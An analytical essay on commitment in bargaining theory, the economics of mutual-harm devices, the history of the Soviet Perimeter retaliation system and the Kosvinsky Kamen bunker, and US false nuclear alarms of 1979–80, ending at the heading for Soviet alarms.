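Being able to commit first can reverse the outcome of a bargain. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, consider two players dividing 12 euros. The proposer makes a single offer, and if the responder rejects it, the proposer gets 2 euros and the responder nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any offer, so the proposer keeps all 12. But if the responder can first announce an irrevocable minimum, it demands 10 euros, and the proposer offers that because the remaining 2 euros match what it would get from a rejection.

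The outcome is less clear if both sides can do this. Schelling imagined a society in which anyone who adds "cross my heart" to an offer can never go back on it. Whoever speaks first wins, because the commitment leaves the other side with what lawyers call the "last clear chance" to avoid disaster. In his example of binding offers sent by post, the party known to be out of reach has an advantage, because no message can deter it. But if each side thinks the other still has the last clear chance, neither will act to avoid disaster.

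Schelling left this as a verbal argument, and the economist Vincent Crawford modeled it in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). Two parties make demands, and if these are incompatible, each privately learns how damaging it would be to back down. A politician, for example, might find out how angry the voters are. The parties then decide simultaneously whether to stick to their demands or accept the other's offer. If both stick, they end up with nothing, even though there were deals both would have preferred. This can happen even when each side's gamble is sensible given what it knows.

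Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen went further in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008), with a model in which such a collision can be almost inevitable. Before the talks, each side can pay a small cost to try to bind itself to a demand, but the attempt may fail. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, neither side gets anything if talks fail, and attempts succeed 80 per cent of the time. If only one side is bound, the other accepts whatever is left, and if neither is bound, they split the units evenly. The table gives one side's average payoff before subtracting the cost of the attempt.

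| This party's choice | Other side stays free | Other side tries to claim everything |
|---|---|---|
| Stay free | 50 | 10 |
| Try to claim everything | 90 | 18 |

Trying to claim everything is better in both columns if the attempt costs less than 8 units, so both sides try. Both attempts succeed 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), leaving the parties with incompatible commitments and nothing to show for them. Each side averages 18 units, when both could have had 50 if neither had tried.

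The parties can't escape by binding themselves to 50 each. If one side has done so, the other will get 50 whether or not it commits, so it can save the small cost of commitment by not committing. The first side then does better by claiming everything, and the parties are back in the bottom right-hand corner of the table.

If each side's attempt to commit succeeds with probability *s*, conflict follows with probability *s*². More reliable commitments therefore make conflict more likely, unless they are completely reliable. At 95 per cent reliability, both sides still try to commit because each hopes the other's commitment will fail, and they fail to agree about 90 per cent of the time. Other outcomes are possible only with complete reliability. In two of them, one side takes everything and the other doesn't try to commit because it knows resistance is hopeless. In a third, conflict is still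 likely. Kahn's two governments, racing to publish their codes, were in much the same position, although their machines would have destroyed far more than the gains from a deal.

Whether commitment leads to conflict depends on when the parties can bind themselves and whether they can back out. Miettinen and Perea's *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (2015) describes conflict as potentially unavoidable when the parties can attempt commitments only before the talks and cannot be certain of success. When both sides can back out and know what it would cost each of them, Chlaß and Miettinen report that the usual result is an efficient deal. Commitment then affects each side's share without reducing the total.

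In other models, bargainers may delay agreement. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments wear off at random times, and the two sides wage a war of attrition until they settle. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024), bargainers can make concessions but incur a penalty for doing so. They either agree immediately or hold out for a while with incompatible demands before one gives way. Such delay is tolerable in a wage dispute, but if a machine will fire at midnight, a delay past midnight results in catastrophe.

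Schelling pointed out that even when both sides want a way out of a failed threat, they may fail to take one, because each way out leads to different terms and they disagree about which to use. A human negotiator can at least reinterpret a promise to save face, but two machines running incompatible instructions would have that option only if someone had programmed it in.

### Working out when a device pays

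Whether a mutual-harm device is worth building depends on how much it raises the chance of a deal and how much worse it makes the outcome if talks still fail. Suppose the builder values a deal at *v*, the ordinary no-agreement outcome at *d*, and the catastrophe at *c*. The device raises the chance of a deal from *q* to *q*′, but it also has a chance *a* of firing by accident, whatever the negotiators do.

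Without the device, the builder gets *v* with probability *q* and *d* otherwise, an average of *qv* + (1 − *q*)*d*. With it, the builder gets *c* if there is an accident. If there is none, it gets *v* when the talks succeed and *c* when they fail. So the device pays only if

(1 − *a*)[*q*′*v* + (1 − *q*′)*c*] + *ac* > *qv* + (1 − *q*)*d*.

Suppose a deal is worth 50 units to the builder, ordinary failure is worth 10 and the catastrophe is worth 0. Talks succeed 80 per cent of the time without the device and 95 per cent with it. The builder averages 42 units without the device and 47.5 with one that never misfires. Accidents reduce this gain of 5.5 units, so the device benefits the builder only if their probability is below about 11.6 per cent (5.5 divided by 47.5).

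That favourable result depends on mild assumptions. If ordinary failure is worth 40 instead of 10, the builder already averages 48 units without the device, so building even a perfect one leaves it worse off. The builder also does worse with the device if ordinary failure is worth 10 but the catastrophe means a loss of 1,000. The 5 per cent of talks that still fail then lower its average payoff by 50 units, more than all the successful deals add.

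These cases follow a simple rule. It makes no difference to the builder whether the device fires because of an accident or because talks failed, so the two can go into a single probability of firing. The device pays only if that probability is below

(1 − *q*)(*v* − *d*) / (*v* − *c*).

If the device makes failing to agree 25 times as bad for the builder, compared with making a deal, then to be worth having it must also make failure more than 25 times rarer. The next table applies this rule to the three cases. In each case, failed talks alone set off the device 5 per cent of the time.

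| Ordinary failure | Catastrophe | Average without device | Average with a device that never misfires | Device pays if total chance of firing is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 42 | 47.5 | 16% |
| 40 | 0 | 48 | 47.5 | 4% |
| 10 | −1,000 | 42 | −2.5 | 0.76% |

If the catastrophe is a loss of a million units, the limit falls to about 1 in 125,000. Kahn's machine would do more damage, so its limit would be lower still. A threatener can't offset this by threatening something worse unless the larger threat reduces the chance of failure in proportion. If talks already succeed 99 per cent of the time, preventing every remaining failure would cut the chance of firing by only one percentage point and would not reduce the risk of accidents.

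The probability of an accident also grows the longer the device stays switched on. At a hypothetical risk of 1 per cent a year, the cumulative risk exceeds the 11.6 per cent allowed in the mildest case during the thirteenth year. A builder who dismantles the device after one negotiation therefore runs a much lower risk of an accident than one who keeps it ready for the next dispute, but gives up any reputation gained from having it.

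### Where the extra deals would come from

The inequality rests on the assumption that a worse no-agreement outcome makes a deal more likely. Nash's theory gives no reason to expect this, because his fully informed bargainers always agree. For the device to make a deal more likely, it must remove some obstacle to agreement.

Private information can be such an obstacle. Suppose party 1 makes one final offer on how to split 100 units, and gets 10 if party 2 refuses. It believes party 2 has an 80 per cent chance of being able to get 10 elsewhere and a 20 per cent chance of being able to get 60. Offering 11 earns party 1 an average of 73.2, while offering 61 earns it only 39. Party 1 therefore offers 11, and one time in five it loses a deal that could have benefited both sides. If a device would leave both sides with 0 after a refusal, party 2's alternatives no longer matter. Party 2 will then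 accept a single unit, so talks always succeed.

But party 1 keeps 99 units in that example because it makes the final offer. If party 2 made the final offer, it would keep 99, and party 1's device would have helped party 2 instead. The example also assumes that party 1 knows how much party 2 dreads the catastrophe. A side that overestimates its opponent's fear may demand too much.

Rasmusen's model suggests another way for the device to help. If toughness raises the risk of breakdown, a party with more to lose from breakdown has more reason to be gentle. But each side may press harder because it expects the other to become gentle. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) found that the probability of conflict in a simple bargaining game does not consistently rise or fall as conflict becomes more harmful to the parties. When conflict does little harm and striking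 first is a large advantage, each side is more aggressive if it expects aggression. Otherwise, each is more aggressive if it expects the other to back down. Making conflict more harmful can move the parties from the first situation to the second, so a builder would have to show in each case that *q*′ is above *q*.

A builder may profit from a device even when it makes agreement less likely. In the earlier example of the demand-tied device, the builder demands 90 of 100 units, and failed talks leave each side with 40 units without the device and 0 with it. If talks without the device would produce an even split 80 per cent of the time, each side averages 48 units. The builder does better with the device if the other side gives in more than about 53 per cent of the time. If the other side gives in 60 per cent of the time, talks fail twice as often as before, but the builder's average rises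 to 54. The other side's average falls to 6, and the combined average falls from 96 to 60.

The prospect of a large loss for the builder limits this kind of extortion too. If the builder would lose 1,000 units in the catastrophe, the other side has to give in more than 96 per cent of the time for the threat to benefit the builder, even ignoring the risk of accidents. The calculation also assumes that only one side has a device. If both have them and make incompatible demands, the builder is in Ellingsen and Miettinen's game, with a much larger loss in the bottom right-hand corner of the payoff matrix.

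### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that the parties can already bind themselves, and don't explain how. Schelling wrote that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make such commitments, so he thought the subject was mainly about who can commit in practice, by what means, and whether the other side will understand. The answers would change if a general maintained the device, if a successor government inherited it, or if it were a program whose code the other side could inspect.

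The inequality also assumes that the target waits for the device and then responds. Schelling noted that a target could act sooner by carrying out the forbidden act before the threat is in place, committing itself to refusing, sharing the risk with others, or making itself impossible to reach, as a racketeer can't sell protection to someone who is never at home. It could also attack the device during construction. Any of these could make a deal less likely than it was before the builder started.

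Real people also don't bargain purely for money. When Chlaß and Miettinen had people play for the 12 euros, responders who could have bound themselves to 10 mostly chose about half. This may ease worries about commitment races, but it also suggests that people care about fairness, and a target that feels cheated may refuse terms it should accept according to the models.

Finally, the calculation includes only the builder's losses. In the mildest example above, a device that never misfires gains each bargainer 5.5 units on average, 11 in all, so both might agree to install it. But if ten bystanders, whom nobody has consulted, would also lose 100 units each in the catastrophe, the 5 per cent chance of failed talks gives them an average combined loss of 50 units.

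## What documents and witnesses show about the Soviet Perimeter system

Perimeter is the closest known case of a government building the kind of commitment to retaliate that bargaining models assume. Soviet engineers began work on it in the 1970s so that the country could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders, and some of them wanted the system to launch without human approval. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a few retired officers and engineers, who contradict each other on whether a person or a machine would give the final order to launch.

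### The fear of losing the leadership

Normally, only the Soviet Union's political leader, as supreme commander, could order a nuclear strike. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book on Russia's arsenal, an attack that destroyed the top leadership and the central command post might therefore have prevented any retaliation, however many missiles survived.

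Soviet leaders who wanted to order a launch before they were hit had very little time. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon based on interviews with former Soviet officials, includes a timetable from General Varfolomei Korobushin. He had been responsible for control systems in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the land-based missiles. He said satellites would detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact and radars would confirm it about 14 minutes before impact. By his account, an order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site from Moscow, so the leaders had more than 10 minutes to decide.

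American Pershing II missiles, which arrived in West Germany in December 1983, could shorten the warning of an attack. Thompson (2009) reported in the Wired article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* that Soviet planners then expected 10 to 15 minutes between the first radar detection and impact. Vitalii Kataev, a former official in the Communist Party's defence department, told Hines that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles. He concluded that their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

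The Pershings cannot be the reason the Soviet Union started Perimeter, though Thompson connects the system with the fears of those years. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993), the newspaper article that first described the system to the public, dates the scheme to the 1970s. Korobushin said that, in response to American flying command posts, the Soviet Union had developed a system by 1977 that could order missile launches.

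Experts and witnesses also disagree about when Soviet forces planned to launch their missiles. Podvig (2026) holds in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that from the early 1970s they mainly expected to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Korobushin said they had prepared to launch before the American warheads landed. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer whom Hines interviewed in 1993, said the basic plan was to strike first in a crisis, because well-informed leaders doubted that their missiles and communications would survive an attack. If Podvig is right, the main plan depended on something like Perimeter, whereas in Korobushin's and Surikov's accounts Perimeter was a backup in case the main plan failed.

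### From activation to launch

Perimeter lies semi-dormant until somebody activates it. The supreme commander issues a preliminary command, which connects the parts of the command network so that a launch order can pass through them. He would normally do this after the early-warning system had reported an attack, but he could do it earlier in a crisis. According to Blair, the activation message gives a protected radio station the part of the missile unlock codes that the General Staff, the highest military body, holds back. Until the message arrives, the people at the station cannot launch anything.

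Once active, the system monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it finds them, it checks whether any line to the General Staff still works. According to Thompson, if a line works and between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, on the premise that officials are still alive to give orders. If no line works, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a deep underground bunker. Thompson writes that this might be a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old officer just out of the academy.

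A launch without the leader therefore requires that he authorised it beforehand, that sensors have recorded nuclear explosions, and that contact with him has been lost. Each condition guards against a different mistake. An earthquake might disturb the seismic sensors, but it would not produce radiation. If a Soviet warhead exploded by accident in Siberia, the leadership in Moscow could still be reached. A broken cable would cut communications without setting off the sensors. The conditions protect less well against a single event that meets two of them at once, such as one nuclear explosion in Moscow during a crisis, when the leader has already authorised a launch.

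If the crew gives the order, it goes by radio to command rockets, which carry transmitters instead of warheads. They fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and the codes. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their own crews, and bombers and submarines can probably receive the signal too. The rockets can deliver the order even if the attack has destroyed every cable and ground station between the bunker and the missiles.

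Blair explained how the parts fit together by describing a test on 13 November 1984. The General Staff sent the activation message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of missile silos in Kazakhstan and relayed the order to one of the large SS-18 missiles there, which flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both long-range missiles, which were fired 40 minutes apart, and saw nothing remarkable in them.

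The test is good evidence that the relay worked, and American tracking data confirmed the two launches. It is much weaker evidence of how the decision to launch was made, because the sensors had no real attack to detect and outside tracking cannot show whether an officer gave the order or the order was automatic. Perimeter entered regular service in January 1985.

### Who would give the last order

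Blair, a former American missile launch officer, wrote that the system needed only a small team to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and was otherwise "totally automated". In his account, the electronics detect the explosions and the broken communications, then form the launch order. His information came from Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed important details.

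One of Blair's informants was Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had spent 30 years in the Strategic Rocket Forces and the General Staff and had helped build Perimeter. Yarynich later emphasized instead that the people in the bunker had a choice. He told Thompson that if there were explosions and all communications had failed, they "can—I would like to underline can—launch". He said the high command had rejected several earlier designs that needed no human.

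The two accounts agree that there are people in the bunker and that the missiles fire without their local crews. They differ over whether the people in the bunker decide whether to launch or only carry out a procedure, and a written procedure may not settle that. Thompson asked Yarynich whether an officer alone underground, with a checklist and every sign that his country had just been destroyed, wouldn't simply launch. Yarynich replied that he could not say what he would do himself.

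The interviews by Hines and colleagues contain a much sharper contradiction. The table sets the main Soviet witnesses side by side.

| Witness | When | Connection with the system | Account of a fully automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | 1992 | Responsible for the rocket forces' control systems | In place, but switched on only in a crisis |
| Surikov | 1993 | Says that he and his staff designed the trigger | Designed, then rejected |
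| Danilevich | By 1995 | Retired general | Explored, then halted as too dangerous and unreliable |
| Yarynich | 2009 | Helped build Perimeter | Earlier versions rejected, so a crew decides |

Korobushin told the Americans that a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger the command rockets without anyone pushing a button. Nine months later, Surikov contradicted him, saying that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected the trigger on the advice of a trusted general, Korobushin himself.

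Korobushin and Surikov both had possible reasons to distort the truth. Korobushin brought up the system while explaining that an American directive on selective nuclear strikes, which press reports linked with plans to target the Soviet leadership early, would have been futile. As a retired Soviet general, he may well have wanted an American to believe that. Surikov may have resented the man who had blocked his design, but he gained nothing obvious by saying that his own work was never used. Danilevich and Yarynich support him on the main point. However, Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that several of the people interviewed agreed with Korobushin that the automatic trigger had been deployed for use in crises.

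Both interviews survive as summaries based on notes, not as transcripts, so a short phrase such as "no need for anyone to push a button" could easily have lost a qualification between the conversation, the notes and the English summary. Hines's team also tried to question people separately so that they would not influence each other, but Korobushin spoke in Kataev's office, with Kataev joining in.

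Podvig holds that Perimeter is only one of several channels for delivering a launch order, and the chapter quoted above, from his own book, says that the system's rockets fly only on a human order. He has studied Russian nuclear forces for decades, but as an outsider, and according to a note in the chapter, almost no information about the command system is public. The chapter relies mainly on Blair's work and two pieces by Yarynich. Blair and Thompson also drew on Yarynich, so the agreement among these three accounts, which are among the best known in English, is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three depend largely on the same colonel.

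### The automatic versions that officials turned down

Soviet designers considered at least two kinds of automatic trigger. Surikov's would have responded to sensors. The other, described in *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, worked like a timer. The supreme commander would activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would launch automatically unless an order to stop arrived within a set period. The leaders could stop the launch if the warning turned out to be false, but retaliation would go ahead if a real attack had killed them.

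The timer removes the need to recognise an explosion, but once it is running, only a stop order can prevent a launch. A communications failure that blocked the order would start a nuclear war even if no attack had occurred, whereas a system that relied on sensors would not launch because of a communications failure alone. The officials who approved Perimeter considered the risk that they might be unable to stop the sequence, and they apparently never deployed the automatic version.

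A 1985 memorandum is the best evidence about the system's early years, because its author was writing for colleagues at the time rather than recalling events later for foreigners. Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*, identifies him as Oleg Belyakov, who headed the defence industry department of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Belyakov complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation was getting too little attention. Under the proposal, the leadership would switch the system to automatic when nuclear war seemed imminent and officially notify the adversary that it had done so.

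Belyakov wanted the automatic option, so he had no reason to pretend that the Soviet Union lacked it. Podvig concludes from the memorandum that nobody operated Perimeter in automatic mode at that time, which seems right. The memorandum can't rule out a later change, and Korobushin was speaking seven years after it. But Akhromeev, who according to Surikov rejected the trigger, remained chief of the General Staff until 1988.

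The plan to notify the adversary shows that at least one senior Soviet official had thought about how such a system could influence the other side. Switching to automatic during a crisis and announcing it would have been a commitment in Schelling's sense. It would have been less reckless than Kahn's permanent machine, since the system would have been on for days instead of decades. The announcement would still have been risky, because putting nuclear forces on high alert can look like preparation for a first strike. An American president told that Soviet retaliation was now automatic might have wondered why Moscow expected to need it.

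### Why the Soviet Union kept it secret

As Dr. Strangelove complained, a deterrent cannot work if it is kept secret, and the Soviet Union hid Perimeter thoroughly. Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator when the system was being built, told Thompson that nobody had informed him of it. George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of the 1980s, had never heard of it either. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, said he hoped the Soviets had been "more sensible than that".

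In a radio interview published by KPBS (2009), Thompson said the Soviet military kept the system secret partly because it was secretive about everything and partly because it feared the Americans would find a way to disable or trick the system if they knew about it. The second reason limits Strangelove's argument. A threatener has to make the target believe in the device without revealing enough for the target to defeat it, and a network of sensors, radio stations and a few special rockets has many parts to attack.

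The third reason was that Perimeter was meant to restrain leaders in Moscow. Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, both told Thompson that it was supposed to stop them from launching too early. Leaders who see an ambiguous radar warning and believe they have only minutes left to retaliate have a strong reason to fire at once. If they know that retaliation will follow even if they die, they can wait to find out whether the warning is real. Zheleznyakov said the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

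To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose the leaders consider a mistaken launch four times as bad as failing to answer a real attack. If waiting means losing the ability to retaliate, they should launch when they are more than 80 per cent sure that the attack is real. If Perimeter gives them a 75 per cent chance of retaliating after they have waited, waiting during a real attack is on average only a quarter as bad, and they should launch only if they are more than about 94 per cent sure. This works even if the Americans know nothing about the system.

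This explanation would account for the secrecy, but the evidence that Perimeter had this effect is weak. Thompson writes that it did the job well during the hottest days of the Cold War, but he gives no example of a Soviet leader holding back because of it. The two witnesses were also looking back on a system that one of them had helped to build, and preventing a tragic mistake is a more attractive purpose than revenge. Korobushin, who ran the control systems, stressed the billions of roubles that the Soviet Union had spent on being able to launch within minutes. The Soviet Union may have built Perimeter so that its leaders could wait, but it kept the option of launching on warning.

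Blair, by contrast, thought Perimeter increased the danger. He wrote that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it clearly rose in a crisis, when the leaders would switch the system on. Perimeter might have had both effects, making leaders less likely to fire in response to a false radar signal while adding a small chance of a launch that no leader had chosen.

Yarynich later came to think that the secrecy no longer served its purpose, and by 2009 he was arguing that Russia should publicise Perimeter so that it could also deter enemies.

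### The bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen

In September 2026, The Sunday Times, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group in exile, published a joint investigation of an underground command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. The Russian military calls the site Object 1335. According to Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), the outlet's reporters used automated scripts and servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus to collect more than two million Russian military procurement documents from a public database during 2024.

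The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia upgrades secret Ural bunker tied to ‘Dead Hand’ nuclear command system* (2026) lists orders between 2018 and August 2024 for at least 22,000 tonnes of steel, 56,500 tonnes of cement and about 600 kilometres of electrical cable. Construction records show at least 24 underground spaces, with the main entrance about 2.5 kilometres from the emergency exits. A former soldier said people could travel through the tunnels by bus. Purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that in November 2020 President Vladimir Putin urged officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control, however modern it already was.

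The bunker's construction does not show what its equipment is programmed to do, so the investigators relied on articles by retired officers, which The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) summarises. Major General Viktor Khalin, who had helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component, wrote in 2022 that its automation system was being prepared for experimental duty at the site. A Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023 after years of trials. In 2026 Khalin wrote that it was technically capable of "an automatic retaliatory strike".

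Khalin also wrote that the system could work in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. According to Khodorkovsky, "automated" means semi-automatic retaliation, while in automatic mode nobody has to decide anything once the leadership has switched it on. Khalin is the most direct witness to the modernised system, and he was writing openly in a newspaper for missile veterans. However, he described only what the equipment can do, and did not say that Russia keeps it in automatic mode or has ever switched that mode on.

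Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear weapons expert at Stanford University, told Danwatch that the simplest explanation was that the Russians were "probably putting the Dead Hand back into operation". The Kremlin did not answer the journalists' questions.

Podvig, whom the Dossier Center also quoted, objected that the system was never switched off, so nobody could have reactivated it. He pointed to a photograph the Dossier Center had found of a poster about the history of the military unit that runs the site. According to the poster, between 1975 and 1980 planners first proposed a command post with "absolute" protection, and construction began in 1982 and has continued since. Podvig accepts that the bunker has had a significant upgrade, but he sees no sign that its purpose has changed. He regards a command system that can survive an attack as a normal part of having nuclear forces.

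Podvig's argument is more convincing on this point. A large building programme could mean either revival or renewal, but the poster and the continued development of command rockets favour renewal. A state that had abandoned the system would be unlikely to have kept replacing its rockets, and Khodorkovsky lists three generations of them, with a fourth, based on the modern Yars missile, planned for delivery by 2025.

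His comments on automation are less clear. In 2006, as The Insider notes, he wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". In 2026 he wrote that the automatic mode Khalin described was not entirely new, because the capability had existed in the 1980s. The two statements are compatible if he means that Perimeter proper is only the rockets and radios, and that the wider command system could have run without people but nobody operated it that way. That reading would also partly reconcile Korobushin with Surikov, since the equipment could have been capable of automatic operation even if its owners had decided not to use it that way.

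Podvig questioned whether the two modes differ much in such a bunker. If the rule is to launch when a red light comes on, he asked, does it matter whether an officer turns the key or the light is wired to the lock? He is more concerned about automating the earlier stage, when people assess warning data and decide whether to issue the preliminary command.

But he also gave a reason to think that people do make a difference. In an incident that Yarynich described in a book, and that Khodorkovsky dates to the 1970s, the rocket forces' command centre sent out a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness. The others recognised the order as an error. The incident shows that soldiers trained to follow a checklist will sometimes decline to, but it does not predict what the bunker crew would do, because that crew would not have the working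 telephones and peaceful surroundings that these officers had.

### American officers with the same authority

The United States had the same fear but relied more on people. Blair reported that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American military commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He presumed this arrangement was still in force in 1993. Blair called it America's own version of the doomsday machine, and its conditions were almost the same as those that would release Perimeter.

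| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who could launch if the leaders were dead | Crew of a protected bunker, after advance authorisation | Military commanders with delegated authority |
| Evidence required | Sensor readings and lost communications | Signs of explosions and lost communications |
| Backup transmission | Command rockets | Communications rockets and aircraft |
| What the rival was told | Nothing | The existence of the airborne command post |

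The Americans also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, called the Emergency Rocket Communications System, and they developed seismic and radiation sensors to detect nuclear explosions. Thompson writes that they never joined these parts into one retaliatory system because they feared accidents. Instead, from 1961 to 1990 they always had an aircraft in the air whose crew could order missile launches if the command centres on the ground were destroyed.

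Delegation gives more people the power to start a nuclear war, and any of them might misjudge a crisis. The Soviet design, by contrast, kept the missiles locked until the leadership released the codes. Both arrangements give up some central control for a better chance of retaliation. A government has more reason to want a machine if it does not trust its officers enough to delegate to them.

Thompson considers the American aircraft stabilising because Washington told the Soviets about it, which made retaliation more credible. But Korobushin listed the flying command posts, along with new missiles, when Hines asked him why Soviet officials had feared an imminent American attack in the early 1980s. He also said the Soviet Union had answered the command posts with a better system of its own. At least one senior Soviet officer therefore took a publicised means of retaliation as preparation for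 a first strike and a reason to compete. Kahn had predicted that his doomsday machine would provoke both reactions.

### Perimeter as a bargaining threat

No Soviet leader is known to have used Perimeter to demand anything. The Americans who would have received such a demand did not know the system existed, so its history contains no case of a target yielding or refusing. Even Belyakov's proposal was for deterrence, since it would have punished only a nuclear attack.

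That proposal could still have put pressure on the other side in a dispute. Suppose Moscow had announced during a standoff with the Americans over Berlin that its retaliation was now automatic. The announcement would have contained no threat to punish a refusal over Berlin, but each further day of the standoff would have carried some additional risk of a malfunction or misunderstanding, and the Americans could have ended that risk sooner by conceding. This is Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", and it would have put just as much pressure on Moscow.

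The discarded timer is closer to a device that punishes failure to agree, because it would have fired if a stop order did not arrive. To turn it into a bargaining threat, a government would only have to replace the stop order with a signed agreement. The threat would then depend entirely on the stopping mechanism, which would have to work every time the other side agreed. Soviet officials did not trust that mechanism, and they rejected the timer even though it would have run only after a warning of attack, when the case for certain retaliation was strongest. A government that only wanted better terms in a negotiation would have less reason to accept the same danger.

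The Soviet Union had the sensors, rockets and secure bunkers for an automatic system, and at least one engineer said he had designed the trigger, so cost and technology were not the main obstacles. Surikov and Yarynich did not say why the high command rejected automatic designs, but Danilevich, quoted by Burr and Savranskaya, said that the Soviet side had found them too dangerous and unreliable. The officials who dropped the timer left the last step to a person, who might refuse. They feared that they might be unable to stop the timer, which is close to Kahn's own objection to his machine.

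A threatener would also have trouble proving that its device was automatic. American intelligence watched the 1984 test without understanding it. Researchers have since had access to interviews with the designers, an internal party memorandum and millions of procurement documents, yet they still disagree about whether someone has to turn a key to launch the missiles. Khalin's statement that the system now had an automatic mode did not settle the question, because outsiders cannot inspect the equipment and a government that wants to be feared has reason to exaggerate.

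## False alarms and accidents in nuclear warning and command

The Soviet officials who turned down a fully automatic Perimeter were worried about mistakes. Nuclear warning systems have produced many false alarms, which give some idea of how often such a device might err. None of these alarms has led to a launch, but people were there to judge them. A machine's response would have depended on its trigger. A warning trigger fires when instruments indicate incoming missiles. A detonation trigger, which resembles Perimeter's conditions, fires when sensors indicate nuclear explosions and communications with the leadership have failed.

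The United States relies on the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which it runs jointly with Canada, to warn of a missile attack. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket launch, and radars then pick up the missile in flight. If the data are ambiguous, duty officers at four command posts discuss them in a conference call. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 78 calls about possible threats to North America in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, or roughly one every four days, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Four alarms in that period led to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in more senior officers, but none led to the final kind of call, which includes the president.

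### Test data and a 46-cent chip

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed about 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls this a distortion. Investigators tried for four months to reproduce the failure and could not. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

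The satellites and radars had detected nothing, which showed that the warning was false. The State Department told American allies by telegram that every command had identified the data as false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes. By then, ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, though the president was not on board the command aircraft. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, crews in underground missile launch centres had also received a preliminary warning.

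A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States, but the president would have had much less time to decide whether to retaliate. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, recounts that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, one night to report 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski believed Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from calling Carter when the aide phoned again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates this call to November 1979, but Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) links it to an alarm seven months later. The numbers in Gates's story fit the later alarm better.

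That alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed 2 submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes, the duty officer ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The screen later showed 2,020 land-based missiles.

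Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and they differed between command posts. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to Carter, the Pentagon's screen at one point showed 220 missiles that had already landed.

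The alarm lasted 32 minutes, although in Podvig's reconstruction NORAD reported that its sensors were clear three minutes after the first false display. Eleven minutes after that report, the Pentagon called a conference, which it then raised to a threat assessment conference. Two minutes later, an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Podvig could find no reasonable explanation for the escalation. The officers kept following their procedures for an attack, although they did not believe one was happening.

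Real submarine-launched missiles could have landed long before the alarm ended. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that during another false alarm, in October 1979, Brzezinski's military assistant William Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". On 6 June 1980 the chip failed again. A software change meant to catch the error did not work, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

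### Soviet and Russian alarms

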